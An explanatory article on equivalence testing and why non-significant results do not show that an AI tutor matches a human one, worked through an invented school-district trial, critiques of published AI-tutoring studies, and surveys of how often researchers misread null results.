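# Equivalence testing and null-hypothesis testing in claims that an AI intervention matches a human one

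## What does it mean to say that an AI intervention matches a human one?

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that the difference between two interventions is too small to matter. Researchers use null-hypothesis testing, the standard method in medicine, psychology and education, to show that a difference exists. Both methods now appear in trials that conclude an AI tutor, coach or therapist did as well as a human one.

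The motive for such trials is usually cost. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, notes that a new intervention may be the better choice if it takes fewer resources than the established one and has similar enough effects. An AI tutor can therefore be worth having if it only comes close to a human tutor, but researchers differ in what they mean by "close". Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, describe AI tutoring as "statistically equivalent" to expert human tutoring for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school, and state how large a difference they were prepared to ignore. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, write that pupils with their AI tutor did "at least as well as" pupils with human tutors, but do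 not set such a limit.

### An invented trial

Both studies are randomised trials, in which researchers use chance to decide who receives which intervention. If students could choose, the keener ones might all pick the human tutor and do better because they were keener. Random assignment removes that explanation. Axelsson points out that the remaining explanations for a difference in results are the interventions themselves, chance imbalance between the groups, and any systematic loss of data.

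It is easy to overlook the comparator, the intervention against which researchers measure the new one. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades. The trial compared access to that tutor with no access to it, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim that AI tutors match human ones.

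Suppose a school district randomly assigns students to an AI tutor or a human tutor, then gives everyone the same test, marked out of 100. Students with the AI tutor average 59 points and those with the human tutor average 60, so the estimated difference (AI minus human) is −1 point. The district decided before the trial that a gap of less than 5 points in either direction would not matter, so the equivalence margin is 5 points.

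Individual scores vary far more than the averages do. Their standard deviation (SD), which measures their spread around the average, is 20 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the students with the human tutor fall between 40 and 80. Dividing a difference by the SD lets readers compare it across tests. The observed gap is 0.05 SD and the margin is 0.25 SD. The undergraduates with access to an AI tutor lost 0.37 SD, which would be 7.4 points on the district's test.

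The gap of 1 point is only an estimate. The true difference is the average gap that would appear if every student in the population could have each tutor under the same conditions, and nobody ever observes it. A different draw of students would have given a different estimate. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling error, and for two groups of n students each it equals

SD × √(2/n).

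With 50 students per group, the standard error is 20 × √(2/50), or 4 points. Because of the square root, halving it takes four times as many students.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The table gives this interval for three sizes of the district's trial. It uses an estimate of −1 for all three to show the effect of trial size, though the estimates from three real trials would almost certainly differ.

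| Students per group | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value for zero difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | −8.84 to +6.84 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 1.41 | −3.77 to +1.77 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | −1.78 to −0.22 | 0.012 |

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain the interval as a summary of many tests. It contains every possible value of the true difference that a test against the data would not reject at the 5% level. With 50 students per group, the interval runs from almost 9 points worse with the AI tutor to almost 7 points better. The "95%" means that over many valid trials, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, not that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

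The p-value in the last column is for only one hypothesis, the null hypothesis that the true difference is exactly zero. It is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when this probability is 5% or less. The same 1-point gap is therefore non-significant with 50 or 400 students per group and significant with 5,000. Someone who looked only at significance could think that two trials disagreed even though they found the same difference. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, two trials both find a difference of exactly 3, but their p-values are 0.13 and 0.003 because their standard errors are 2 and 1.

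People with statistical training misread these numbers too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, researchers and statisticians, and found widespread misunderstanding in all groups. A common mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The 0.80 in the top row does not mean there is an 80% chance that the two tutors are equally good.

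### Errors and power

A type I error is rejecting a true hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. What each error means for a school depends on which hypothesis the researchers set out to reject. In a null-hypothesis test, a type I error means reporting a difference between tutors when there is none, and a type II error means missing a difference that exists.

Equivalence testing starts from the hypothesis that the tutors differ by the margin or more. A type I error then means telling the district that the AI tutor is equivalent when its students in fact end up 5 or more points away from the others, possibly below them. This is the more serious error for a district about to replace its tutors. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) limits the probability of falsely concluding equivalence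 to 2.5%.

Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when the true difference has a stated value. For a null-hypothesis test, that conclusion is that a difference exists. If students with the AI tutor truly scored 5 points lower, the test would detect a difference in about 24% of trials with 50 students per group and about 94% of trials with 400 per group. A power figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the test and the assumed true difference. Axelsson warns that a power calculation for detecting a difference has little relevance to whether a trial is large enough to show equivalence.

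### Four claims behind "as good as"

Let D be the true difference, AI minus human, and let δ (delta) be the margin. A report that an AI tutor is "as good as" a human one can express any of four claims.

| Claim | Meaning | In the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| No difference detected | The test does not reject D = 0 | The data are compatible with a gap of zero, and with other gaps as well |
| Equivalence | D lies between −δ and +δ | The true averages are less than 5 points apart |
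| Non-inferiority | D is greater than −δ | Students with the AI tutor average less than 5 points below the others, or do better |
| Superiority | D is greater than 0 | Students with the AI tutor average higher |

Equivalence, non-inferiority and superiority are claims about D itself, whereas "no difference detected" describes the outcome of a test and puts no limit on D. The three claims about D can overlap. With a margin of 5 points, an AI tutor that truly raises scores by 2 points more than a human tutor does is superior, equivalent and non-inferior. One that raises them by 8 points more is superior and non-inferior but not equivalent. One that raises them by 2 points less is equivalent and non-inferior, even though the human tutor is better. Axelsson admits that such combinations can look counter-intuitive and suggests keeping statistical and practical significance apart, because a difference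 can be real and still too small to matter.

Most schools that ask whether an AI tutor is as good as a human presumably want to know whether it is non-inferior, since they would also accept one that teaches better. Equivalence testing suits cases where a difference in either direction would be a problem. The European Medicines Agency associates it mainly with biosimilars, near-copies of existing biological medicines whose makers must show that the copy acts like the original.

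The agency's draft requires the whole 95% confidence interval for D to lie above zero for a claim of superiority, above −δ for non-inferiority, and between −δ and +δ for equivalence. Northcutt and colleagues used a 90% interval for equivalence, as is standard with two one-sided tests, which check the data against each end of the margin separately.

A paper's claim can change within a few paragraphs. In the trial by the LearnLM Team, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 answered mathematics questions online, and some of those who made a mistake got help by chatting with either a human tutor or the AI. With the AI, 93.0% then answered the same question correctly, against 91.2% with a human, and the team calls the AI "just as effective". Within a few more attempts, 95.4% with the AI and 94.9% with a human had overcome the underlying misconception, which the team reports as "no meaningful difference". On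 the first question of the next unit, 66.2% with the AI and 60.7% with a human answered correctly, which the team describes as "a clear advantage" for the AI.

That last gap of 5.5 percentage points had a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian relative of a confidence interval) from −1.4 to +12.4. The team put the probability that the AI was better at 93.6%. This is decent evidence for superiority, though "clear" is generous when the interval still includes a small disadvantage. The claim "just as effective" is weaker, because without a margin a reader cannot tell how large a shortfall it would have allowed.

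### Outcome, population and time

Those results also differ from one another, so the claim that an AI matched a human is incomplete unless it names the outcome. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete definition of an outcome into six elements: the domain, such as depression or algebra; the specific measurement; the metric, such as a final score or a change from the start; the cutoff, if there is one; the type of variable, continuous or categorical; and the time point.

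A loose definition lets a team choose among results afterwards. Ying and colleagues describe a trial registration that names only the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12. Up to 27 different results could fit that description, so a team that hopes to report a match has a good chance of finding one.

Whether an AI intervention matches a human one can depend on the domain measured. *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by East Money, describes a University of Cambridge trial that randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 to Khan Academy's AI tutor, one-to-one help from a teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. The students then worked on hard mathematics problems in two rounds of 20 minutes. The AI tutor may have helped students to keep up their effort, but it did less well than the teacher at helping them to master the problems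 and at easing stress. The headline of Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026), on what appears to be the same study, gives only the overall result. In StudentBench, equivalence held for the quantitative part of the GRE but not for the verbal part.

Most of this evidence covers only short-term results. Northcutt and colleagues tested students after a single hour of tutoring, and the LearnLM Team followed the effects of a tutoring session no further than the start of the next unit. Neither trial can support a claim about what students remember at the end of a school year. Students who do no better than the other group right after tutoring might still be ahead by then, whether their tutor was human or AI.

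The population studied also matters. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors. One found signs of gains among struggling middle schoolers who practised mathematics, and the other found that an AI assistant hurt college students' grades. The studies used different tutors, so the students' age may not fully explain the difference, but a result from one group does not reliably predict the result in the other.

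The intervention also needs to be defined carefully. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (2025), a guide for trials of internet-based treatments, warns against equating the treatment with the software, which is typically only the main part of a larger regimen. In the LearnLM Team's trial, expert human tutors read every message the AI drafted before a pupil saw it. They approved 76.4% with at most one or two characters changed, and edited or rewrote the rest. The trial therefore compared a human tutor working alone with an AI under human supervision, so it doesn't show how the AI would have done by itself.

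For the school district, a complete claim of equivalence might concern 14-year-olds in its schools who take a 100-point algebra test one week after ten tutoring sessions. The claim would be that their average score after sessions with an unsupervised AI tutor is within 5 points of their average after sessions with a human tutor.

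## Why does a non-significant difference not show that there is no difference?

A non-significant result means that the data do not rule out a true difference of zero. They usually do not rule out many other differences either, some of which may be large enough to matter. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling trials with non-significant results "negative". The word implies that a trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to provide evidence of one.

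### The argument step by step

In the school district's trial with 50 students per group, students with the AI tutor scored 1 point lower, and the p-value was 0.80. Someone might argue from this as follows:

1. If the tutors were equally good, a gap of 1 point or more would be common in a trial of this size.
2. The observed gap is therefore compatible with equally good tutors.
3. The tutors are therefore equally good.

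The first two statements are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because a 1-point gap would also be unsurprising if the tutors did differ.

Researchers can run the same test for any other size of true difference. The p-value is 0.32 for the hypothesis that students with the AI tutor truly score 5 points lower, and 0.13 for the hypothesis that they score 5 points higher, so researchers can reject neither. The data fit a true disadvantage of 2 points exactly as well as they fit no difference, because both values lie 1 point from the estimate and have a p-value of 0.80.

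The 95% confidence interval, from −8.84 to +6.84, contains every value that such a test would not reject. Zero stands out only because researchers conventionally test it. If they had tested a disadvantage of 5 points, the same data would have failed to reject that too, and nobody would conclude that the AI tutor leaves students exactly 5 points worse off. Even an estimate of exactly zero, with a p-value of 1, would not show that there is no difference, because the interval would still run from −7.84 to +7.84.

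### Weak studies and "no difference"

If a district treated every non-significant result as a match, running a worse trial would often make it more likely to find a match. The table gives the probability of a non-significant result when the true gap is 5 points, which is the district's margin, and when it is a trivial 1 point.

| Students per group | True gap of 5 points | True gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
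| 20 | 88% | 95% |
| 50 | 76% | 94% |
| 400 | 6% | 89% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | 29% |

With 20 students per group, the trial would miss a 5-point gap 88% of the time. With 5,000 per group, it would usually detect even a 1-point gap, so the most precise trial in the table is the least likely to find "no difference" between two tutors whose results differ by too little to matter in practice.

Noisy test scores, like a small sample, make a real difference harder to detect. If a shorter or carelessly marked test raised the standard deviation from 20 to 30 points, a trial with 50 students per group would miss the 5-point gap 87% of the time instead of 76%. A company that wants to advertise its AI tutor as no different from a human one therefore has little reason to pay for a large trial or a reliable test.

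In *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, Cohen (1990) recalls a fellow doctoral student who used only 20 cases per group, got non-significant results and went on to "demolish an important branch of psychoanalytic theory". A study of that size had a 33% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect if one existed.

Altman and Bland describe the same mistake in a clinical trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although their reported sample-size calculation called for 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as if there were no difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences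 in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

In another of their examples, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack showed a significant effect on mortality. Pooled together, the trials showed that the drugs reduced mortality by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase, the main drug in those trials.

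### ChatGPT's hints and human tutors' hints

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared written hints for mathematics problems. They recruited adults with at least a high-school degree through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. They excluded 120 of the 394 participants for skipping or not finishing some of the work, which left 274.

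Participants were randomly assigned to receive hints from human tutors, hints from ChatGPT or no hints, and to work on one of four subjects: elementary algebra, intermediate algebra, college algebra or statistics. They answered three test questions, worked through five practice problems, and then answered the same three questions again. Participants without hints were still told whether their answers were right and could ask for the final answer to a problem, but not the steps.

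Undergraduates with tutoring experience had written the human hints in advance, so nobody in this study received live tutoring. The ChatGPT hints were worked solutions from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than current models. About 32% of its solutions were wrong. Bhandari checked every solution and dropped the problems with wrong ones before the experiment, so the study compared human hints with ChatGPT hints that a person had screened.

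| Hints | Participants | Score before | Score after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |
| Human tutors | 86 | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| None | 90 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |

The gain with ChatGPT's hints was significantly larger than the gain without hints (p = 0.011), but did not differ significantly from the gain with human hints (p = 0.416). In their title, Pardos and Bhandari call the gains from ChatGPT's and human hints "equivalent". Their abstract more accurately reports that the two kinds of hints did not differ significantly, and that only ChatGPT's hints had a significant advantage over no help. Pardos and Bhandari set no equivalence margin, ran no equivalence test and published no confidence intervals for the differences.

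The other comparisons show the problem with the title. The study found that ChatGPT's hints were better than no hints, but human hints did not differ significantly from no hints (p = 0.087). If a non-significant difference meant no difference, ChatGPT's hints would be as good as human hints, and human hints would be no better than no hints. ChatGPT's hints would then be no better than no hints, which contradicts the study's finding.

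A confidence interval would have shown how uncertain the study's estimate was. The gains differed by 5.4 percentage points, and a p-value of 0.416 corresponds to an estimate about 0.8 standard errors from zero. The standard error would therefore be about 6.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly −8 to +18. This reconstruction is rough because the p-value came from a test on ranked data, not on the averages. It suggests that ChatGPT's hints could have been moderately worse than human hints or much better. The gains were also measured coarsely, with a three-question test on which each question was worth 33 points, so the observed difference is about a sixth of a question.

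The groups also started at different levels. Before the practice problems, participants given ChatGPT's hints scored 10 points lower than those given human hints, and they scored lower in all four subjects. They had more room to improve, and even after their larger gain they finished 4.6 points behind. Pardos and Bhandari describe the groups as even at the start because the differences within each subject were not significant. This again treats a non-significant difference as no difference, this time with only 16 to 28 people per group.

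In an earlier pilot with 77 participants, the same researchers found significantly larger gains with human hints. They attribute this largely to participants in the ChatGPT group who started with nearly perfect scores and could hardly improve.

Press coverage left out most of these complications. Dolan (2025), in *AI math tutor*, reported that AI "can be just as helpful as a human tutor" and wrongly said that both kinds of hints significantly outperformed no hints.

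### Can researchers ever accept the null hypothesis?

Ronald Fisher, who did much to establish significance testing, stressed that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. Cohen recalls that Fisher's system has no alternative hypothesis and that Fisher "violently opposed" the one Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced.

Neyman and Pearson wanted a method for making decisions. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that their ideas found practical use in industrial quality control, where people often had to decide before they could resolve every uncertainty. A factory, for example, has to ship a batch or hold it back. Accepting a hypothesis in this sense means acting as if it were true, at a known risk of error.

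A school district also has to decide whether to buy the AI tutor, so this is a fair defence of acting on a non-significant result. But it works only if the risk of accepting a worse tutor is low. If students scored 5 points lower with the AI tutor than with a human one, a district that treated a non-significant result as a match would wrongly accept the AI tutor in 76% of trials with 50 students per group.

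Neyman later also used power to interpret completed studies. *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results*, a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, points to a 1955 paper in which he used power to work out which differences a non-significant result rules out.

In a 1988 textbook, Cohen called it "always strictly invalid" to conclude from a non-significant result that there is no difference, but thought that researchers could properly conclude that a difference is negligible. They would first choose the largest difference they consider negligible, then recruit enough people to have high power to detect it. If the result is still non-significant, they may conclude that the true difference is no larger than that. Mayo quotes the passage at length in Error Statistics' *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016).

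A non-significant result is stronger evidence against a gap when the study has more power. Suppose the district tests 252 students per group, which gives the conventional 80% power to detect a 5-point gap. An estimate of −3.4 points would be non-significant, but its 95% interval would run from −6.9 to +0.1, so the district could not rule out a loss of 6 points. With 416 students per group, power rises to 95%, and a non-significant result is much better evidence against a 5-point gap in either direction.

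A non-significant result may not be evidence for zero difference even when a study has high power. With 416 students per group, an estimate of −2.7 is narrowly non-significant, although it lies closer to −5 than to zero. *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (Greenland, 2012) describes a similar case with 1,000 patients on a new treatment and 1,000 on a placebo. Adverse events occur in 48 patients on the treatment and 32 on the placebo, so the estimated risk is 1.5 times as high. The p-value for no added risk is 0.07, and the power to detect a doubled risk is over 85%. The data are about 2.3 times as probable under a doubled risk as under an unchanged one, but a researcher who relied on non-significance and high power might declare the treatment safe.

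Researchers can also choose a difference that makes the power look high. Greenland was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a possible link between gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, and suicidality. The defence's expert calculated that the trials had 80% power to detect a relative risk of 3.18, meaning a risk 3.18 times as high with the drug. The expert's figure was the one that gave 80% power, and the plaintiffs had never claimed that the risk was so large. The power to detect a doubled risk was under 25% on the expert's own assumptions, and under 10% using the rate of suicidality among the placebo patients in the gabapentin trials. Those trials had three cases in total, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, a measure close to the relative risk for rare events, ran from 0.11 to 41.

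Mayo accepts Greenland's arithmetic but argues in Error Statistics that it does not refute Cohen. On Mayo's reading, Cohen never said that such data favour exactly zero over the alternative. He allowed only the conclusion that the difference is smaller than one the test had high power to detect. That reading seems right, though it leaves Cohen with a much more modest claim than "no difference".

Mayo thinks power is "too coarse" because it ignores how close the estimate came to significance. Her alternative, severity, uses the actual result. To assess the claim that students with the AI tutor are less than 5 points behind, the district would assume that they are exactly 5 points behind and calculate the probability that a trial would give a worse estimate than the observed −1. With 50 students per group, this probability is 84%. It is higher than the power for the same gap, which is only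 24%, because the observed estimate was close to zero.

The remaining 16% is the probability of an estimate of −1 or better if the AI tutor really lowers students' scores by 5 points. This is the one-sided p-value for a 5-point gap, so it gives the same information as severity, and the district could also report it directly. It is well above the 2.5% that the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline allows for a false conclusion of equivalence. With 400 students per group, the probability falls from 16% to about 0.2%.

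Some psychologists defend a less demanding standard, which would let researchers accept a null hypothesis after a good effort to find an effect and tolerate occasional errors. But a district needs to know how often those errors would occur, and the "good effort" standard does not specify an error rate.

Established sciences sometimes accept hypotheses of exactly zero difference. *Beyond Statistics*, an article on accepting the null hypothesis in mature sciences, gives the example that light travels at the same speed in every direction. Physicists could build that assumption into a theory and test the theory's other consequences. No comparable theory predicts that an AI tutor and a human tutor will raise scores by exactly the same amount, and it would be surprising if they did.

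### The power approach

Drug companies once used a formal version of Cohen's argument to show that a generic drug delivers the same amount of active ingredient into the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, calls it the power approach. It has two requirements:

- The difference between the drugs is not significant at the 5% level.
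- The estimated power to detect a difference as large as the equivalence margin is at least 80%.

The second requirement excludes very small studies, but Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that a more precise study can fail under this approach where a less precise one passes. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is non-significant and the power is high enough, so the drugs pass as equivalent. With a standard error of 2, the power is even higher, but the difference is significant, so the drugs fail.

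The school district would get the same strange result. With 400 students per group and an observed gap of 1 point, the tutors would pass, since power is 94% and the gap is non-significant. With 5,000 students per group, the same gap is significant, so the tutors would fail, even though the 95% interval from −1.78 to −0.22 is far inside the 5-point margin. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) argue in *The Abuse of Power* that measuring a difference more precisely should make it easier to conclude equivalence.

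The power approach also makes the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence hard to see. Schuirmann reports that many people took this risk to be 5%, because the test of no difference used that level, while others took it to be 20%, the complement of the required 80% power. The maximum risk depended on the size of the study. He calculated that it was about 6% for a study with around 12 participants and 12% for a much larger one, and that it would approach 20% as studies grew larger.

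That maximum occurs at an intermediate level of precision. In a very precise study, researchers would almost never declare equivalence wrongly, but they would also almost never declare it correctly for drugs that do differ, but by an amount well inside the margin. Schuirmann found that a pair of one-sided tests against the two ends of the margin always performs better if researchers choose the error level appropriately. BEBAC, a consultancy for bioequivalence studies, says the power approach is now "of historical interest only" and that no regulator except the FDA ever adopted it.

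Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) described a common belief among biologists that a non-significant result with high power strongly supports the null hypothesis. Pardos and Bhandari later made a similar argument. They calculated that their study had 92% power to detect a difference of 0.5 SD between ChatGPT's hints and human hints, and concluded that it was "sufficiently powered".

They did not explain why a difference smaller than 0.5 SD would be unimportant. Their power to detect a difference of 0.25 SD, the margin in the school district's trial, would have been only about 39%. By the same rough reconstruction as before, 0.5 SD on their test is about 22 percentage points, which is more than the 15 points that separated ChatGPT's hints from no hints. A study that can reliably detect only differences that large could easily miss the entire benefit of a tutor's help.

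### Power computed from the result

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate observed power, which is the power the test would have if the true difference equaled the one they observed. They take the result as support for the null hypothesis if observed power is high, and as inconclusive if it is low. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations after an experiment.

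The calculation adds no information. Let *z* be the estimate divided by its standard error. For a one-sided test at the 5% level,

p = 1 − Φ(z) and observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Both formulas depend only on *z*, so anyone who knows the p-value can work out the observed power. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of 50%, and any non-significant result has less. (In a two-sided test the figure can very slightly exceed 50%.) A researcher who looks for a non-significant result with high observed power will therefore never find one in this kind of test.

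Comparing non-significant results by their observed power is misleading because it can favor the one with the larger gap. Suppose two trials with 50 students per group find gaps of 1 and 7 points. Neither gap is significant, and the observed powers are 6% and 42%. If higher power made a null result more convincing, the trial with the 7-point gap would be better evidence that the AI and human tutors are equally effective. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

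Hoenig and Heisey show that a related method also fails. Some researchers calculate how large a difference their study had high power to detect, then treat that value as an upper limit on the true difference. In Hoenig and Heisey's example, a study has an estimate of 2 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is non-significant. The data do not reject a true value of 4, which lies inside the interval. But the method would rule it out, because the study would have had a 97.4% chance of a significant result if the true value were 4.

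Replication Index accepts this criticism for a single non-significant result but objects to a general ban on calculating power after a study. Collecting the data does not change a study's true power. If an observed difference is too uncertain to show what the power was, it is also too uncertain for planning the next study, yet many critics recommend using it that way. In one of its examples, the estimated power is 65%, but the confidence interval for the difference is consistent with power anywhere from 6% to 99%.

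Power calculations can also be useful across many studies. If a set of studies had low power and almost all of them reported significant results, researchers have probably left the non-significant ones unpublished. This is a good reason to keep the calculation, but it does not justify inferring from one non-significant trial that two tutors are equally good.

### Narrow intervals

Some non-significant results are good evidence that a difference is small, and a confidence interval shows which ones. Hoenig and Heisey advise researchers to look at all the values that the data do not refute. If these cluster tightly around zero, the true difference is probably close to zero, but if they range widely, failing to reject zero is weak evidence that the difference is small.

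In the district's trial with 400 students per group, the difference was not significant, and its 95% interval ran from −3.77 to +1.77. This is good evidence that the tutors are close, because every value in the interval is a difference of less than the 5 points that would matter. The trial with 5,000 students per group found a significant difference, but it is better evidence that the tutors are close because its interval is narrower. The trial with 50 students per group had the highest p-value of the three and gave the weakest evidence of a match.

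A small trial can still be useful if researchers report its interval. Greenland argues that a study of any size can contribute data as long as people take its imprecision into account, and that intervals provide the minimum information needed to combine it with other studies. Most trials of clot-dissolving drugs, for example, had non-significant results on their own, but researchers learned much more by combining them.

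The school district could also choose a sample size large enough to give a narrow interval. If it expects a gap of about 1 point, it needs at least 193 students per group for the 95% interval to stay within 5 points of zero. It should recruit more than that, since the observed gap may be larger than expected.

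## How often do medicine and education make this mistake?

In most surveys of published research, about half or more of the articles that discuss a non-significant result treat it as showing no effect. Researchers have also checked whether trials in medicine and education were precise enough to support that conclusion.

### "Negative" trials in medicine

Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978), in *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, checked whether 71 randomised trials with "negative" results had each enrolled enough patients to detect a 25% or 50% improvement over the control treatment. If 20% of patients die on the control treatment, for example, a 25% improvement would lower that to 15%, and a trial would need about 900 patients per group for 80% power to detect it.

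Of the 71 trials, 67 had more than a 10% chance of missing a 25% improvement, and 50 had more than a 10% chance of missing a 50% improvement. The confidence intervals are better evidence, because low power does not show that a particular trial missed anything. The 90% interval included a 25% improvement in 57 trials and a 50% improvement in 34. Freiman and colleagues concluded that many treatments described as "no different from control" had not received a fair test.

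*Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Moher, Dulberg and Wells, 1994) checked whether trials had improved since this survey, which it noted had been cited more than 700 times. It covered all 383 randomised trials that three leading medical journals published in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990. It classed 102 as negative, and power could be calculated for 70 of those. Only 16% of the 70 had at least 80% power to detect a 25% difference, and 36% had that much power to detect a 50% difference.

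Moher and colleagues concluded that the problem of low statistical power had not changed over time, but they had only 15 to 24 trials for each year. The share with enough power to detect a 25% difference was 2 of 16 in 1975 and 6 of 24 in 1990, which is compatible with a large improvement or none. Reporting of sample-size calculations did improve, from none of the 22 negative trials in 1975 to 16 of 37 in 1990. But only 20 of the 102 negative reports commented on whether the observed difference was large enough to matter to patients.

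In *Claims of Equivalence in Medical Research* (2000), Greene, Concato and Feinstein examined 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that claimed equivalence. About two thirds relied on a non-significant test for a difference, and only 23% had set an equivalence margin in advance.

### Articles that report "no effect"

The largest recent count comes from psychology. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant result of their own. The articles came from ten journals and were published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% of such articles (95% interval 76% to 85%) treat the result as showing that there is no effect. About 5% discuss the possibility that an effect exists and the study failed to find it. None of the 599 specified the smallest effect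 of interest, so none had a basis for calling an effect negligible.

The 81% includes past-tense statements such as "there was no difference between the groups", which some authors may intend as shorthand for "we found no significant difference". When an article contained several statements, the researchers picked the one that best revealed its authors' understanding, and this was often the incorrect one. A stricter count of only claims about people in general, such as "men and women do not differ", gives 58%. Both figures depend on judgement, since two coders working independently agreed on whether a statement was a mistake only 79% of the time.

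Other surveys give broadly similar rates. *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* (Aczel and colleagues, 2018) examined abstracts in three psychology journals, and *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald) examined abstracts in leading economics journals. Murphy and colleagues also cite two older surveys of psychology articles, by Finch and colleagues and by Hoekstra and colleagues.

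| Survey | Material | Share that reported "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Finch and colleagues | 150 articles from one journal, 1940 to 1999 | 38% |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | 242 articles from one journal, 2002 to 2004 | 63% |
| Aczel and colleagues | 137 non-significant findings in abstracts, 2015 | 72% |
| Fitzgerald | Abstracts in leading economics journals | over 72% |
| Murphy and colleagues | 599 articles from ten journals, 2009 to 2021 | 81% |

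The surveys used different journals and different rules, so the rising percentages do not show that psychologists are getting worse. For instance, Finch and colleagues accepted softer statements such as "the groups were similar", which Murphy and colleagues counted as mistakes. In Murphy and colleagues' survey, the rate was 82% in 2009 and 78% in 2021. This change is uncertain enough to be consistent with a real improvement or a slight deterioration.

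People often say that about half of papers make this mistake. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane based that figure on 791 articles in five journals (*Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance*, 2019). A 2026 paper in *PNAS* also puts the rate at about 50% of research papers and conference presentations, according to Times Higher Education's *'Flawed' use of non-significant data 'killing further research'* (2026). The University of Oxford, where one of the paper's authors works, attributes that number to other sources, so it is probably not a new count.

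None of these surveys gives a separate rate for trials of AI. The mistake also occurs in the study of ChatGPT's hints, but one example is not enough to estimate how common it is in such trials.

### Large school trials with wide intervals

The best figures for education concern the precision of trials. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 randomised trials with more than 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England commissioned 82 of them, and the National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance, a US government body, commissioned the other 59. Both funders publish all results, so the sample does not favour successful programmes.

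The average effect was 0.06 SD, and the average 95% interval was 0.30 SD wide. Of the 141 effects, 32 were significantly above zero, four were significantly below, and 105 were non-significant. An interval of average width around the average effect would run from −0.09 to +0.21 SD. US pupils' scores on standardised reading tests rise by about 0.23 SD between fifth and sixth grade, so a typical trial could not distinguish a slightly harmful programme from one worth most of a year's progress in reading.

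These intervals are wide for such large trials. The median trial had 2,386 pupils, and the median interval was 0.24 SD wide. If pupils' scores were independent, a trial of that size split evenly into two groups would give an interval about 0.16 SD wide. The actual intervals are wider partly because pupils who share a school or a teacher tend to get similar results, so 100 pupils from one school provide less information than 100 pupils from 100 schools.

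Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, in this case no effect and a positive effect of a plausible size. The data favoured a positive effect by at least three to one in 23% of trials and no effect by the same ratio in 38%. The remaining 40% were uninformative. So only about half of the trials that did not support a benefit provided evidence that the programme had no effect, and that evidence was mostly moderate.

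Even the EEF's response to the study blurred this distinction. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis counted only trials with Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 as uninformative. Nevill, in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, described uninformative trials as those with a Bayes factor of 3 or less, which would also include the 38% of trials whose data favoured no effect.

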